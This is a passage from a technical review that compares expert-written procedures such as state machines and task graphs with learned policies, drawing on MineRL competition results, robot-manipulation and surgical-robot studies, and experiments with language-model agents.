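On the house task, the hybrid lost to the engineered agent on all three questions. Both replayed the same kind of building script, so the difference in results comes from how they reached the site, and random wandering was apparently good enough for that. For caves, Goecks and colleagues write that both agents with a state machine beat cloning on every measure, but their table shows the cloned agent slightly ahead of the engineered one for best and fastest performance. The gaps are negligible, but a state machine with a random walk gained nothing over cloning on the task that consists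 almost entirely of searching.

Comparing the hybrid with the engineered agent isolates the effect of the learned walking policy, but no comparison isolates the effect of the state machine, because every agent that had it also had the scripts. Using the same state machine to switch between cloned policies, one for each sub-task, would have tested the value of the expert's ordering separately. The cloned agent also had no access to the labelled images, so it may have done worse partly because it lacked information rather than structure.

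### The 2021 leaderboard

The competition itself compared KAIROS with stronger learned agents than a plain clone. To combine the tasks, the organisers took each TrueSkill rating, subtracted the average for that task, and divided by the standard deviation across teams, or by 1 if that was larger. They then averaged the four results. Shah and colleagues give these scores for the top three teams and the organisers' cloned baseline:

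| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average score over the other three tasks was −0.05, against 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL, although nobody made much progress on the house task. Even its lead over the cloned baseline came mostly from the waterfall, which accounted for 0.81 of the 0.88 points. Shah and colleagues think that a second round of judging might well have ranked the top three differently.

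Neither runner-up used an expert's list of sub-tasks. The obsidian agent used a network with memory and learned from the demonstrations and its own practice. Memory helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode there, whereas similar agents without memory wandered off. NotYourRL also trained a network by imitation. The team tried adding a learned reward but left it out because it made no visible difference to the agent's behaviour.

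Both teams did write a few small rules. NotYourRL removed senseless key combinations, such as forward and backward together. The obsidian agent tended to end episodes early, so its designers let it end one only when the probability it assigned to ending exceeded a threshold. This threshold constrains one irreversible action and requires far less work than a state machine for the whole task.

The pen scores are the hardest to reconcile with the case for state machines, since the pen task has the richest procedure of the four and NotYourRL beat KAIROS on it by 1.59 to 0.15. This may be due to the drifting position estimate, which the KAIROS agent used to find the animals and then the pen again. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent finished the pen, because the scores are relative and an agent could rank well by failing less badly than the rest. Milani and colleagues report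 that judges in 2021 declared a draw in 80% of comparisons.

### GoUp and the 2022 competition

In 2022 the organisers supplied a much better starting point, a large policy called VPT (Video PreTraining) that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft. They also released over 600 hours of demonstrations. Every leading entry could now get around the world, and the entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. One might expect an expert's procedure to improve these abilities.

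The winner, GoUp, again used a state machine. Its designers noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern of walking around, finding a target and doing something to it. A version of VPT, fine-tuned on recordings of cave searches, controlled the walking. Separate networks, each trained on 1,750 to 10,000 labelled images, recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops.

GoUp used both a classifier network and a script to choose a building site. When the classifier detected flat ground, the script made the agent take a few actions and checked how the image changed. The script could also level the ground by digging or adding blocks, and if that failed, the agent moved on and searched again. Other scripts then built the house's pillars, walls and doors one after another. They used straight lines in the image to correct the agent's heading, whereas the KAIROS scripts simply replayed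 a recording.

| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Cloned baseline | KAIROS | Better human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.35 | 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.32 | 2.42 |
| Pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.41 | 2.46 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.36 | 2.34 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.36 | 2.43 |

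UniTeam, which finished second, had no expert-written procedure. Its agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps at most. UniTeam scored higher than GoUp at finding caves and slightly lower on the pen, and these differences cancel almost exactly. GoUp's whole lead therefore comes from the waterfall and the house, where its scripts carried out most of the task.

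The third-placed team, voggite, used a much lighter form of expert knowledge. It started from the cloned baseline, gave rare but important actions more weight in training, and listed "trigger" actions that mark a change of stage. For example, after pouring the water, the agent should start climbing down to take a picture of the waterfall. After a trigger, the program adjusted the probabilities of the agent's actions. The agent scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, well above the baseline's −0.23, but did no better than the baseline on the pen task. Some of the gain could have come from the reweighted training.

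Too much changed between the two KAIROS entries to attribute the later result to dropping the state machine. The team had won with a state machine, then came back without one and finished slightly below the cloned baseline. The 2022 agent learned from demonstrations and from people's preferences between videos, an ambitious method to train in four days on one graphics card, and one of the competition's advisers gave it a research prize. The baseline had also improved, because it now started from VPT. Scores from different years are also not comparable, since each depends on which other agents took part.

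### Success rates on the same tasks

A more recent paper makes it possible to see how often these agents actually succeeded. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduce a learned agent called Mirror and compare it with the earlier entries:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
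| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Mirror, without action labels | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with action labels | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Human | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which fits the benchmark's eleven test worlds per task. GoUp's 18% on the pen would then be two successes in eleven. That is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time has a 9% chance of failing eleven times in a row. But all ten learned versions compared, including several that take written instructions, scored zero on both the pen and the house. GoUp's ten successes in eleven on the house are far more than luck could explain.

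Ryu and colleagues credit GoUp's successes on the last three tasks to pre-programmed sequences of actions. The pattern across tasks supports this. Expert knowledge helped most with the house, which needs a long and exact series of block placements. It helped least with the cave, which has hardly any procedure to write down. GoUp did worse than UniTeam on that task, although both built on VPT.

The judges' more detailed answers suggest why GoUp lost on the cave task. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, compared the agents on separate qualities and found that GoUp reached areas likely to contain caves but often did not find one. They suspect its cave detector was at fault. GoUp also made waterfalls at closer to the human rate than the other agents did, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. An expert can easily script the steps of pouring the water, walking away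 and turning round, but the agent needs some other way to choose a beautiful spot.

The scripts also failed in situations that the experts who wrote them had not planned for. Ryu and colleagues report that GoUp placed its water and then stopped moving once it was underwater. Mirror swam out because it had learned from recordings of people doing so. An expert has to think of this case to cover it, as the KAIROS team did with its sub-task for escaping water.

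These results do not show whether agents with state machines follow procedures more faithfully. The judges rated how good the result looked, how fast the agent was and how human it seemed, but nobody counted how often an agent performed steps in the wrong order. *BEDD* does include judgements of which agent did less harm, but it predicts that an agent acting at random would do well on that question. Similarly, the cloned fighter in the study by Broll and colleagues broke no rules because it died so soon.

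### What learned Minecraft agents can do now

Mirror has two networks. One was trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and predicts what the screen would show next if a competent person were playing. The other works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that picture. In the version without action labels, the second network learned entirely from the agent's own attempts to follow the predictions, and five hours of play per task were enough for the results above. Learned agents have closed most of the gap to people at finding caves and matched the best scripted entry at waterfalls, but they have not solved the pen and house tasks.

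Other recent agents are strong on short tasks. In an evaluation with over 800 tasks, *GROW* (2026) reports average success rates of 59.6% on tasks such as reaching and harvesting objects, and 49.0% in combat. *MineEvolve* (2026) tested language-model planners on making items from Minecraft's technology tree, in which each tool requires materials that only earlier tools can collect. Three existing planners using GPT-5.5 completed 61% to 75% of the easier tasks.

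Mirror's longest task was to find a diamond, starting with an empty inventory, which can take an hour of play. The version with action labels succeeded in 5.5% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent that had held the record. People given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of attempts. The version that taught itself without labels made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes but found no diamonds.

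For this task, Ryu and colleagues did write a procedure. Its rules use the agent's inventory, its health and whether a menu is open to select a short text prompt that gives the video network a subgoal. The rules guide the agent but don't constrain it, because they forbid no action and the network that presses the keys never receives the subgoal. Without the rules, the agent could not manage tasks this long.

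This is better evidence for the value of an expert's ordering than either competition, because the rules set the order of the subgoals and the learned networks choose all the actions. The task also suits such rules unusually well, because the inventory shows exactly whether the agent has a stone pickaxe, whereas an agent has to judge from an image whether a fence is closed. The expert doesn't need to fix a complete order, either. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 24 milestones on the way to killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, and notes that agents need not reach them strictly in that order.

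### Learned choices in a commercial game

In the 2021 KAIROS agent and in GoUp, walking was learned and experts wrote the plan. *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning* (Gotojuch, 2025) reverses this division in *60 Seconds!*, a commercial game in which the player has a minute to collect supplies from a house and reach the exit. Hand-written code moved the agent and carried out each behaviour, while neural networks chose what it did.

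The agent ran on a behaviour tree with five behaviours: idling, exploring, collecting an item, depositing items at the exit and evacuating. Gotojuch first wrote the whole tree by hand. Simple rules chose the next behaviour, and the agent picked its next item at random from those it had spotted. He then used a network for each choice instead. If a network returned no choice, the tree fell back on the hand-written version, so the agent could always continue. The networks learned from rewards and from recordings of the best 7% of over eight million games.

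Every learned version did worse than the hand-written tree. Each played 1,000 games on the standard levels, and the table gives the range over three rounds of training. Completion is the share of games in which the agent got out in time, and the collection score, from 0 to 1, measures how much it brought back.

| Version | Completion | Median collection score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tree | 57% | 0.33 |
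| Learned choice of item | 48–51% | 0.23–0.26 |
| Learned choice of behaviour | 11–14% | 0.21–0.23 |
| Both choices learned | 12–15% | 0.23 |

The network for choosing items did worse than choosing at random. Gotojuch still took the best of these versions, which combined a learned choice of item with a hand-written choice of behaviour, and compared it with 18,947 people who volunteered through the game. Both played the same five new levels, the first of which was treated as practice. On the other four, people completed 89% of their games with a median collection score of 0.47, while the agent completed 59% and scored 0.31. The agent coped with unfamiliar levels about as well as with familiar ones, but it played like a beginner. The hand-written tree was not included in the test, so the results cannot show how much of the gap to human players was due to the network.

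The integration worked. The networks ran inside an ordinary behaviour tree in a published game, and the agent played valid games even when its choices were poor. Many of the problems were specific to the project. The training software crashed when Gotojuch turned on behaviour cloning, so he had to use a different imitation method. The software could also load less than a quarter of the demonstrations he had prepared. Training the first and best pair of networks took over 36 hours, and he stopped after three rounds.

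Two other problems would matter in any such system. First, the networks received distances without directions. Suppose the agent is 10 metres from the exit and can see two items, each 5 metres away, one towards the exit and the other directly away from it. Collecting the first leaves the agent 5 metres from the exit, while collecting the second leaves it 15 metres away. The networks received the same distances for both items, so they could not learn to prefer the first. Gotojuch suspects that missing information about positions held back both networks.

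The other problem was in the expert's part of the design. Behaviour trees normally make it easy to interrupt a behaviour, but this one did not choose another until the current one had finished. If the network picked a distant item late in the game, the agent had to go and get it, even when that left too little time to reach the exit. A network that chose only items therefore also reduced the number of games the agent completed. A written condition that sent the agent to the exit whenever the remaining time approached the time needed to walk there would probably have prevented many of these losses, whatever the network chose.

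## Evidence from robots: task graphs around learned movement skills

In the winning Minecraft entries, scripts did most of the precise work, so nobody could separate the value of the expert's ordering of sub-tasks from that of the scripts. Robot experiments from 2025 and 2026 separate the two better, because learned policies make the movements and an explicit structure only decides which movement comes next. But experts seldom wrote that structure, so most of these experiments don't test expert knowledge directly. In some systems a program extracted the structure from demonstrations, and in others it came from the user's instruction or another model.

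### Vision-language-action models and long procedures

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Engineers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots, mostly by behaviour cloning. One example is π0, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave π0 an image from a fixed camera, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, the gripper's position and an instruction. At each step, the model output seven numbers: shifts in three directions, rotations about three axes, and a command to the gripper.

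A robot's instruction usually stays the same for the whole task, so a robot told to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer has to work out from the latest images whether to grasp, place or close. Zhu and colleagues trained 11 existing policies on five demonstrations per task and tested them on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks with several steps each. None succeeded in more than 30% of runs. Even after getting past the first step, general-purpose vision-language-action models completed only 40.9% of the tasks.

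Such low success also blocks a common remedy, letting the model practise by trial and error. One model, VLA-Adapter, failed all 640 of its practice runs on these tasks, so it had no successes to learn from.

### Towers of Hanoi: rules recovered from demonstrations

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the robot moves a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one. It moves one block at a time, can use a middle platform, and must never put a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* blocks, so 7 for three blocks and 15 for four. The order of moves also depends on the number of blocks, since the first block goes to the right platform when there are three blocks and to the middle one when there are four.

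Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, built a system that finds the rules of such a task from demonstrations:

1. A person demonstrates single skills, such as moving one block, and labels each one.
2. The program stores a picture from before and after each demonstration, and the person marks which pictures show the same arrangement.
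3. The arrangements become the nodes of a graph and the skills become its arrows. A solver searches for the simplest set of preconditions and effects that would produce this graph.
4. A planner uses the preconditions and effects to find a sequence of skills that leads from the start to the goal.
5. A learned policy carries out each skill, receiving only the positions of the objects involved in it.

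The tests covered six simulated settings, including kitchen work, assembly and a forklift storing pallets, with 30 episodes for each of five random seeds. The baselines were a policy cloned from whole runs and two hierarchical policies, in which a learned upper level chose the steps. On the Hanoi puzzle, all three failed completely, even with 500 full demonstrations. The symbolic system solved it reliably from demonstrations of single skills, and its remaining failures came from inaccurate movements, not from wrong plans. With five demonstrations, the system had only limited success on the three-block puzzle, but after five more of reaching and placing, it succeeded more often than a version trained from scratch on 30 demonstrations.

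The person in this system supplied labels and matched pictures, which takes no knowledge of planning, and the solver treated the resulting graph as complete and free of errors. The planner derived the order of moves from the rules, so nobody had to write it down. The experiment therefore supports explicit rules but does not test an expert's procedure. An expert who listed the seven moves for three blocks would have had to write a new list for four.

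Lorang and colleagues gave their policies the objects' positions, with some noise added. Duggan and colleagues gave a similar system camera images instead and compared it with π0, again in simulation. The symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking, and π0 on 300 recordings of the puzzle. One version of π0 worked from the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received the correct next command from an optimal plan, such as placing the blue block in the middle area, and got a new command only when the simulator confirmed that it had carried out the last one. The results are averages over 50 test episodes:

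| | Symbolic system | π0, one instruction | π0, correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (MJ) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

Differences in accuracy on single moves, rather than planning, are enough to explain the three-block results. If each move succeeds independently, seven in a row succeed with probability 0.99⁷ = 93%, 0.87⁷ = 38% and 0.596⁷ = 3%, all close to the measured rates. The match is partly luck, because many runs of π0 with one instruction failed within the first four of 14 pick and place steps, and most of those that got further finished. Still, Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to imprecise movement. The symbolic system had a separate object detector, and its policies received only the objects that mattered for the current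 skill, which gave it an advantage in movement that has little to do with the order of steps.

The four-block puzzles provide better evidence for explicit rules. With a success rate of 87% per move, π0 with one instruction should have solved about 12% of them, or six in 50, but it solved none. It moved the first block to the right-hand platform, as it had learned to do with three blocks. The symbolic system had not trained on a four-block puzzle either, but its planner could work out the new order of moves.

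Of these experiments, the one that gave π0 the correct plan comes closest to directly testing a written procedure around a learned policy. The order of sub-tasks and the test for completing each one were perfect, yet this version never finished a puzzle. With four blocks, it also carried the first block towards the right-hand platform when the command named the middle one, and it succeeded only when it accidentally dropped the block on the middle platform as it passed. A state machine that always selects the correct sub-task is useless if the policy does not carry it out.

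Duggan and colleagues did not expect this, since splitting tasks into steps had helped in π0's original tests. Splitting was also associated with higher success in Ma and colleagues' furniture assembly. The wide variety of moves behind each kind of command may have made the policy less precise, while the version with one instruction may have partly memorised a whole run. The result may therefore reflect this training set, but it is a reason to test whether a policy follows its sub-task commands before building a state machine that issues them.

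The difference in energy use is much larger than the difference in success. Training took about 40 hours for π0 and 34 minutes for the symbolic system, and π0's training used about 80 times as much energy. An episode with three blocks used 7.96 kJ with π0 and 0.83 kJ with the symbolic system. Counting the energy spent on failed episodes, π0 used about 23 kJ per solved puzzle and the symbolic system about 0.9 kJ. These figures cover only the computer's energy use and leave out the original training of π0. Including that training would widen the gap, although that energy is spread over every task the model is used for.

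### Household tasks: rules supplied in advance

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) gave the agent action rules in advance instead of having it infer them. Each rule states an action's preconditions and effects, for example that a fridge must be open before the agent can take an apple out of it. These rules are closer to expert knowledge, but they describe single actions and don't specify the order of steps in a job.

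The agent first explores a simulated home through its camera and records the facts that matter for the goal. A language model then writes a plan, while a mask removes every token that could not continue an action the rules permit. A search program compares many plans by their estimated distance from the goal. The actions are simulator commands, such as opening a container, so the experiment involves no motor control.

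The tests used 200 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. The baseline was the same language model choosing one action at a time from the current image. With the largest model, at 27 billion parameters, the full system raised success from 62.5% to 99.0% in VirtualHome and from 26.9% to 95.5% in ALFWorld. With a model of four billion parameters, it reached 94.5% and 90.3%. Among models choosing actions directly, Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 91.0% and 50.8%.

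These comparisons combine several changes, because the direct policies also lacked the program that guided exploration and kept the record of facts. A further test isolates the mask. Every version in it used the 27-billion-parameter model and planned from the same recorded facts:

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
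| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, ruling out impossible actions was almost enough by itself. In ALFWorld it doubled the success rate but left two thirds of the tasks unfinished, because an agent can keep taking possible actions without getting closer to its goal. Plans in ALFWorld are also longer, at up to 30 actions compared with up to eight in VirtualHome. An expert's procedure could replace some of the search, since it specifies which of the possible actions leads towards the goal.

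Most of the remaining failures came from perception. For instance, the camera model could miss a fork that blended into a tabletop, and no rule about actions can recover an object missing from the record. The agent also executes its finished plan without checking the scene again. This works in a simulator where actions have predictable effects, but a real robot that dropped the fork would continue without it.

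### Tracked plans and task graphs on real arms

Zhu and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons on a real robot. Engineers supplied their system, NS-VLA, with general rules for splitting instructions and tracking steps, and the user's wording set the order of the steps. A small robot arm attempted ten tasks ten times each, with objects placed at random. NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, and VLA-Adapter, the network it is built on, succeeded in 40.

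A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but tracking the plan can explain only part of it. Success rose by 20 percentage points on each type of task, from 53.3% to 73.3% for picking up an object, from 40% to 60% for moving one, and from 30% to 50% for picking one up and placing it somewhere. Picking up an object is a single step, so there is no plan to track. Zhu and colleagues prove that on a one-step plan their system acts exactly as the underlying network would with the same weights. The gain on picking must therefore come from training, perhaps because recordings of longer tasks also contain examples of picking.

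Their simulated tests support the same conclusion. The full system succeeded in 40.6% of 500 LIBERO-Long episodes. It still succeeded in 38.0% without the plan tracker at run time, but in only 28.2% without a training stage in which it practised and learned from its own successes. Removing both the step-by-step instructions and the tracker reduced success to zero, but this overstates their value. VLA-Adapter averaged 29.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points, which suggests that one run failed entirely and that the comparison used that run. NS-VLA averaged 45.3% over three runs.

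*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute Fraunhofer IPK, presents a design much closer to an expert's sub-task graph. Each node of the graph holds an instruction, the conditions for starting, succeeding and failing, and the robot or person assigned to the step. In one example, the robot uncovers a marked board and a human sprays it. The graph lets the robot start wiping when the cameras detect the spray. The paper describes no way of learning the graph, so presumably a person writes it.

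Chavan and colleagues have not yet tested the graph, and they leave the correct ordering of steps, recovery and success on the full task to future work. Their 75 trials, in which a real robot arm handled surgical instruments, measured only whether visual cues help the robot find the right place. With a coloured ring drawn on the camera image, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials. Without the ring, it succeeded in 20 of 25, and in all five failures it put an instrument in the wrong one of two containers. Guessing would produce such failures, because the instruction mentioned only the "highlighted" container and nothing was highlighted. A version trained to attend to the right region, and told "left" or "right" in words, also succeeded in all 25 trials.

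Other groups want to avoid relying on an expert to write the task structure. *GraSP-VLA* (Neau, Falomir and colleagues, 2025) derives planning rules from human demonstrations and uses them to choose between vision-language-action policies on a real robot. A language model can also propose the structure, but its proposals need checking. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5, since superseded, for 50 Tower of Hanoi plans, 42 were optimal and eight were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans.

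*CABTO* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds two checks into a system where language models propose the actions for a behaviour tree. A planner tests whether the actions are enough to complete every task, and trial runs test whether each controller has the effects listed in its description. For example, an action for putting an apple in a drawer would fail the second check if its description did not require the drawer to be open. An expert's graph can contain both kinds of mistake, so the same checks would be useful there.

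### Surgery with a learned high-level policy

The most impressive long procedure by a learned system did not use an expert-written state machine. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to clip and cut the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder, which is one stage of removing the organ. The robot completed this stage without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and had not appeared in training.

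In *SRT-H* (2025), a high-level policy gives instructions in words, and a low-level policy turns them into movement. According to the project page, the high-level policy produces an instruction for the current sub-task, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that selects which one the low-level policy receives. In one recording, the clip applier is about to close on both tubes, and a correction redirects it to one.

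The robot could recover from failures because people deliberately started some demonstrations from one, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to continue. Such demonstrations counter the compounding error of cloned policies. According to The Robot Report, an earlier robot from the same researcher, Axel Krieger, relied on specially marked tissue and a rigid surgical plan. Krieger compared that approach to driving along a carefully mapped route, and the new one to navigating any road.

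*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) brings expert knowledge in through the training data, which consists of over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders. The researchers divided the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal into 17 sub-tasks with a fixed order, using terms from a consensus among surgeons. The operator grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right, returning the instrument to its starting position after every clip and cut. The researchers recorded each sub-task separately, so every recording already had its label. The robot thus learned an order set by people, but nothing forces it to keep to that order during an operation.

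Eight successes out of eight also leave much uncertainty, because a robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The anatomy in the recordings was comparatively easy. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the tissues for abnormalities such as a duct and artery that crossed, and people had already exposed the two tubes.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions without corrections, without wrist cameras, without further training of the high-level policy on corrections, and without separate high and low levels. They did not test a version that replaced the learned high-level policy with a fixed list of the 17 sub-tasks and a test of whether each was complete, so the experiment cannot show that a learned order is better than a written one.

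### How far the type of task explains the results

The gallbladder procedure has the same order every time, and the robot had about 1,000 demonstrations for each sub-task. The hard part is handling soft tissue that varies from one animal to the next. In the four-block puzzle and the household tasks, handling is easy or absent, but the robot needs an order it has not practised. Explicit rules are most useful when the order is new, because a planner can combine them in new ways. They are also more useful when demonstrations are scarce, although the cloned policies failed even with 500 Hanoi demonstrations, which suggests that more recordings do not always make up for missing rules.

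π0 failed with a correct plan because it could not reliably carry out single moves, not because of the type of task. Specifying the order of sub-tasks cannot fix that. A learned high-level policy has an advantage in such cases if it can issue small corrections. An expert's state machine normally has no sub-task for "a little to the left", so if the low-level policy misses its target, the machine can only repeat the sub-task or start a recovery script.

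The two approaches could also be combined. The most serious ordering error in the gallbladder procedure would be cutting a tube before the clips are in place, because the cut is irreversible. If the robot did this in 1% of operations, there would be a 92% chance that eight tests would not reveal it. An expert could add one rule that blocks the scissors until the robot has placed three clips on that tube, and leave every other decision to the learned policy. The program can easily count the clips the robot has applied, but it would still need the cameras to confirm that each one had closed around the tube.

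## Language-model agents: showing, telling or enforcing the procedure

A robot with a good plan can still fail a sub-task because of a poor grip. A language-model agent, by contrast, acts mostly by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a booking, and a program can read each call exactly and block it. Researchers can therefore keep the procedure fixed and change only how they apply it: as text in the prompt, as an instruction for the current step, or as a rule that a program enforces.

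### From a written procedure to a state machine

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, describe how to build a state machine around a language model. Someone who understands the task writes down the ideal order of work, makes each phase a state and adds a state for handling errors. Each state has its own short prompt. In their main example, the agent answers questions by querying a database, and the machine has six states:

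1. Init: the program lists the tables.
2. Observe: the model looks at what the relevant tables contain.
3. Solve: the model writes a query.
4. Verify: the model judges whether the result answers the question, and submits it if so.
5. Error: the model investigates a failed command.
6. End.

Most transitions depend on matching text. An error message leads to the Error state, a successful table description to Solve, and a successful query to Verify. When matching text can't determine the next state, a language model chooses it. A cap on the number of transitions prevents endless loops.

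Wu and colleagues compared the machine with ReAct, a widely used method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, guided by one long prompt with worked examples. They also edited the ReAct prompt to follow the same workflow as the machine, so that one version had the procedure as text only. The results cover 1,034 questions:

| Method | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
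|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct with the workflow as text | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| State machine | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, the text version achieved about half of the state machine's improvement. With GPT-4, it did slightly worse than the original prompt, while the state machine gained nine points. The state machine is cheaper because its longest prompt for a single state has 400 tokens, whereas the ReAct prompt has 2,043 and is sent with every call. Part of the gain in success may come from these shorter, more focused prompts rather than from the fixed transitions.

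*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard operating procedure that a person writes as pseudocode in ordinary language. A program turns it into a graph with actions as nodes and conditions on the arrows between them. At each step, the model can call only the functions that belong to the next nodes, and the function it calls indicates which branch it has chosen. If two branches use the same function, the program first prompts the model to pick a branch.

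On 134 ALFWorld household tasks, GPT-4 succeeded in 88.8% with this system and 84.3% with ReAct, a difference of six tasks. The system also reached 99.8% accuracy on a customer-service benchmark that the researchers built. But the model sometimes ignored the procedure. When the task was to examine an object under a desk lamp, the model was supposed to pick up the object but tended to pick up the lamp. Restricting the available functions presumably could not prevent this, because the model was allowed to use the pick-up function and chose what to pick up.

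A state machine can also move a step from the model to ordinary code. In one example by Chen and colleagues, a model that answers questions about the objects in a scene often miscounts them. Their state machine has the model classify the question first. If the question asks for a number, the model only lists the relevant objects, and code counts them.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) applies a StateFlow-type state machine to engineering simulations, which can take dozens of dependent operations. The agent tries each step on a temporary copy of the simulated structure. The machine commits the step only after the software runs without errors and the agent checks that the result makes physical sense. At each transition the program rebuilds the model's prompt from stored records, so a long run does not overload it. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems.

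### The case against leaving the procedure in the prompt

*FlowBench* (2024) tested how well language models plan when given the workflow. Of three formats, flowcharts gave the best compromise between performance and ease of use, but even the best model tested, GPT-4o, performed unsatisfactorily. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding is weak evidence about current agents.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a program should control the order of work and call the model only for tasks such as writing a summary. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If the model decides what to do next, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If it makes each of the 17 decisions correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets the whole sequence right with probability 0.99¹⁷, or about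 84%. They argue that a stronger model would raise this figure but never to 100%, whereas a three-line loop visits every page.

Their computer-using agent follows this design. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. A public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

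The argument shows that written instructions cannot guarantee that an agent follows a procedure, but not that the agent will fail often enough to matter. A program that enforces the procedure can still misjudge whether a step is finished if it relies on a model to decide. Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory work with no known structure may be better left to the model.

### One procedure, four ways to deliver it

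Zhang and colleagues measured how much the method of delivering the procedure matters. In their tests, an agent manages a purchasing project, and a brief lists the steps with their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one halfway through and changes some prerequisites. Each conversation contains five traps: two requests for steps whose prerequisites are unfinished, two new mentions of finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. It also contains one genuine order to redo a finished step.

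Each step has one of four statuses at any time:

- Cancelled: the user has called it off.
- Done: there is a receipt for it.
- Blocked: at least one prerequisite is not done.
- To do: none of the above.

The receipts make the completion test exact. Each step has a completion code that appears only in the brief, and each request carries a new work-order number. The agent carries out a step by writing a receipt, which is a line that contains both. The receipt proves that the agent chose the right step and did not repeat an old answer. If the agent merely writes that the work is finished, the status does not change.

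A conversation counts as a success only if the agent carried out every requested, eligible step exactly once, honoured the genuine request to redo a step, and did nothing blocked, cancelled or unrequested. A program checks this by matching the receipts character for character. On ten-step projects, an agent with only the conversation to rely on handled 91% of the scored turns correctly but succeeded in 38% of conversations.

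The four versions of the agent differ in how they receive the state of the project:

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The brief and the conversation so far |
| Checklist | The same, plus the correct status of every step at every turn |
| Directive | The transcript, plus one instruction about the requested step, such as "already done, do not redo" |
| Enforcement | The directive, plus a gate that refuses to record a step that is blocked, cancelled or done without an order to redo it |

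In the directive and enforcement versions, the agent's own model extracts the graph of steps from the brief. Another call to the model, the matcher, identifies which step each message refers to. The checklist has an advantage over both versions because it shows the true state rather than the extracted one.

In one conversation, the agent had already arranged the insurance certificate when the user asked for the delivery insurance again, giving a new work-order number but not asking for the work to be redone. The agent given the transcript repeated the work. The agent given the checklist also repeated it, after noting that the checklist marked the step as done. The agent given a directive confirmed the earlier work and did nothing more.

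### Success under each version

These are the success rates on ten-step projects, and each rate is calculated from 128 conversations. The models are Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

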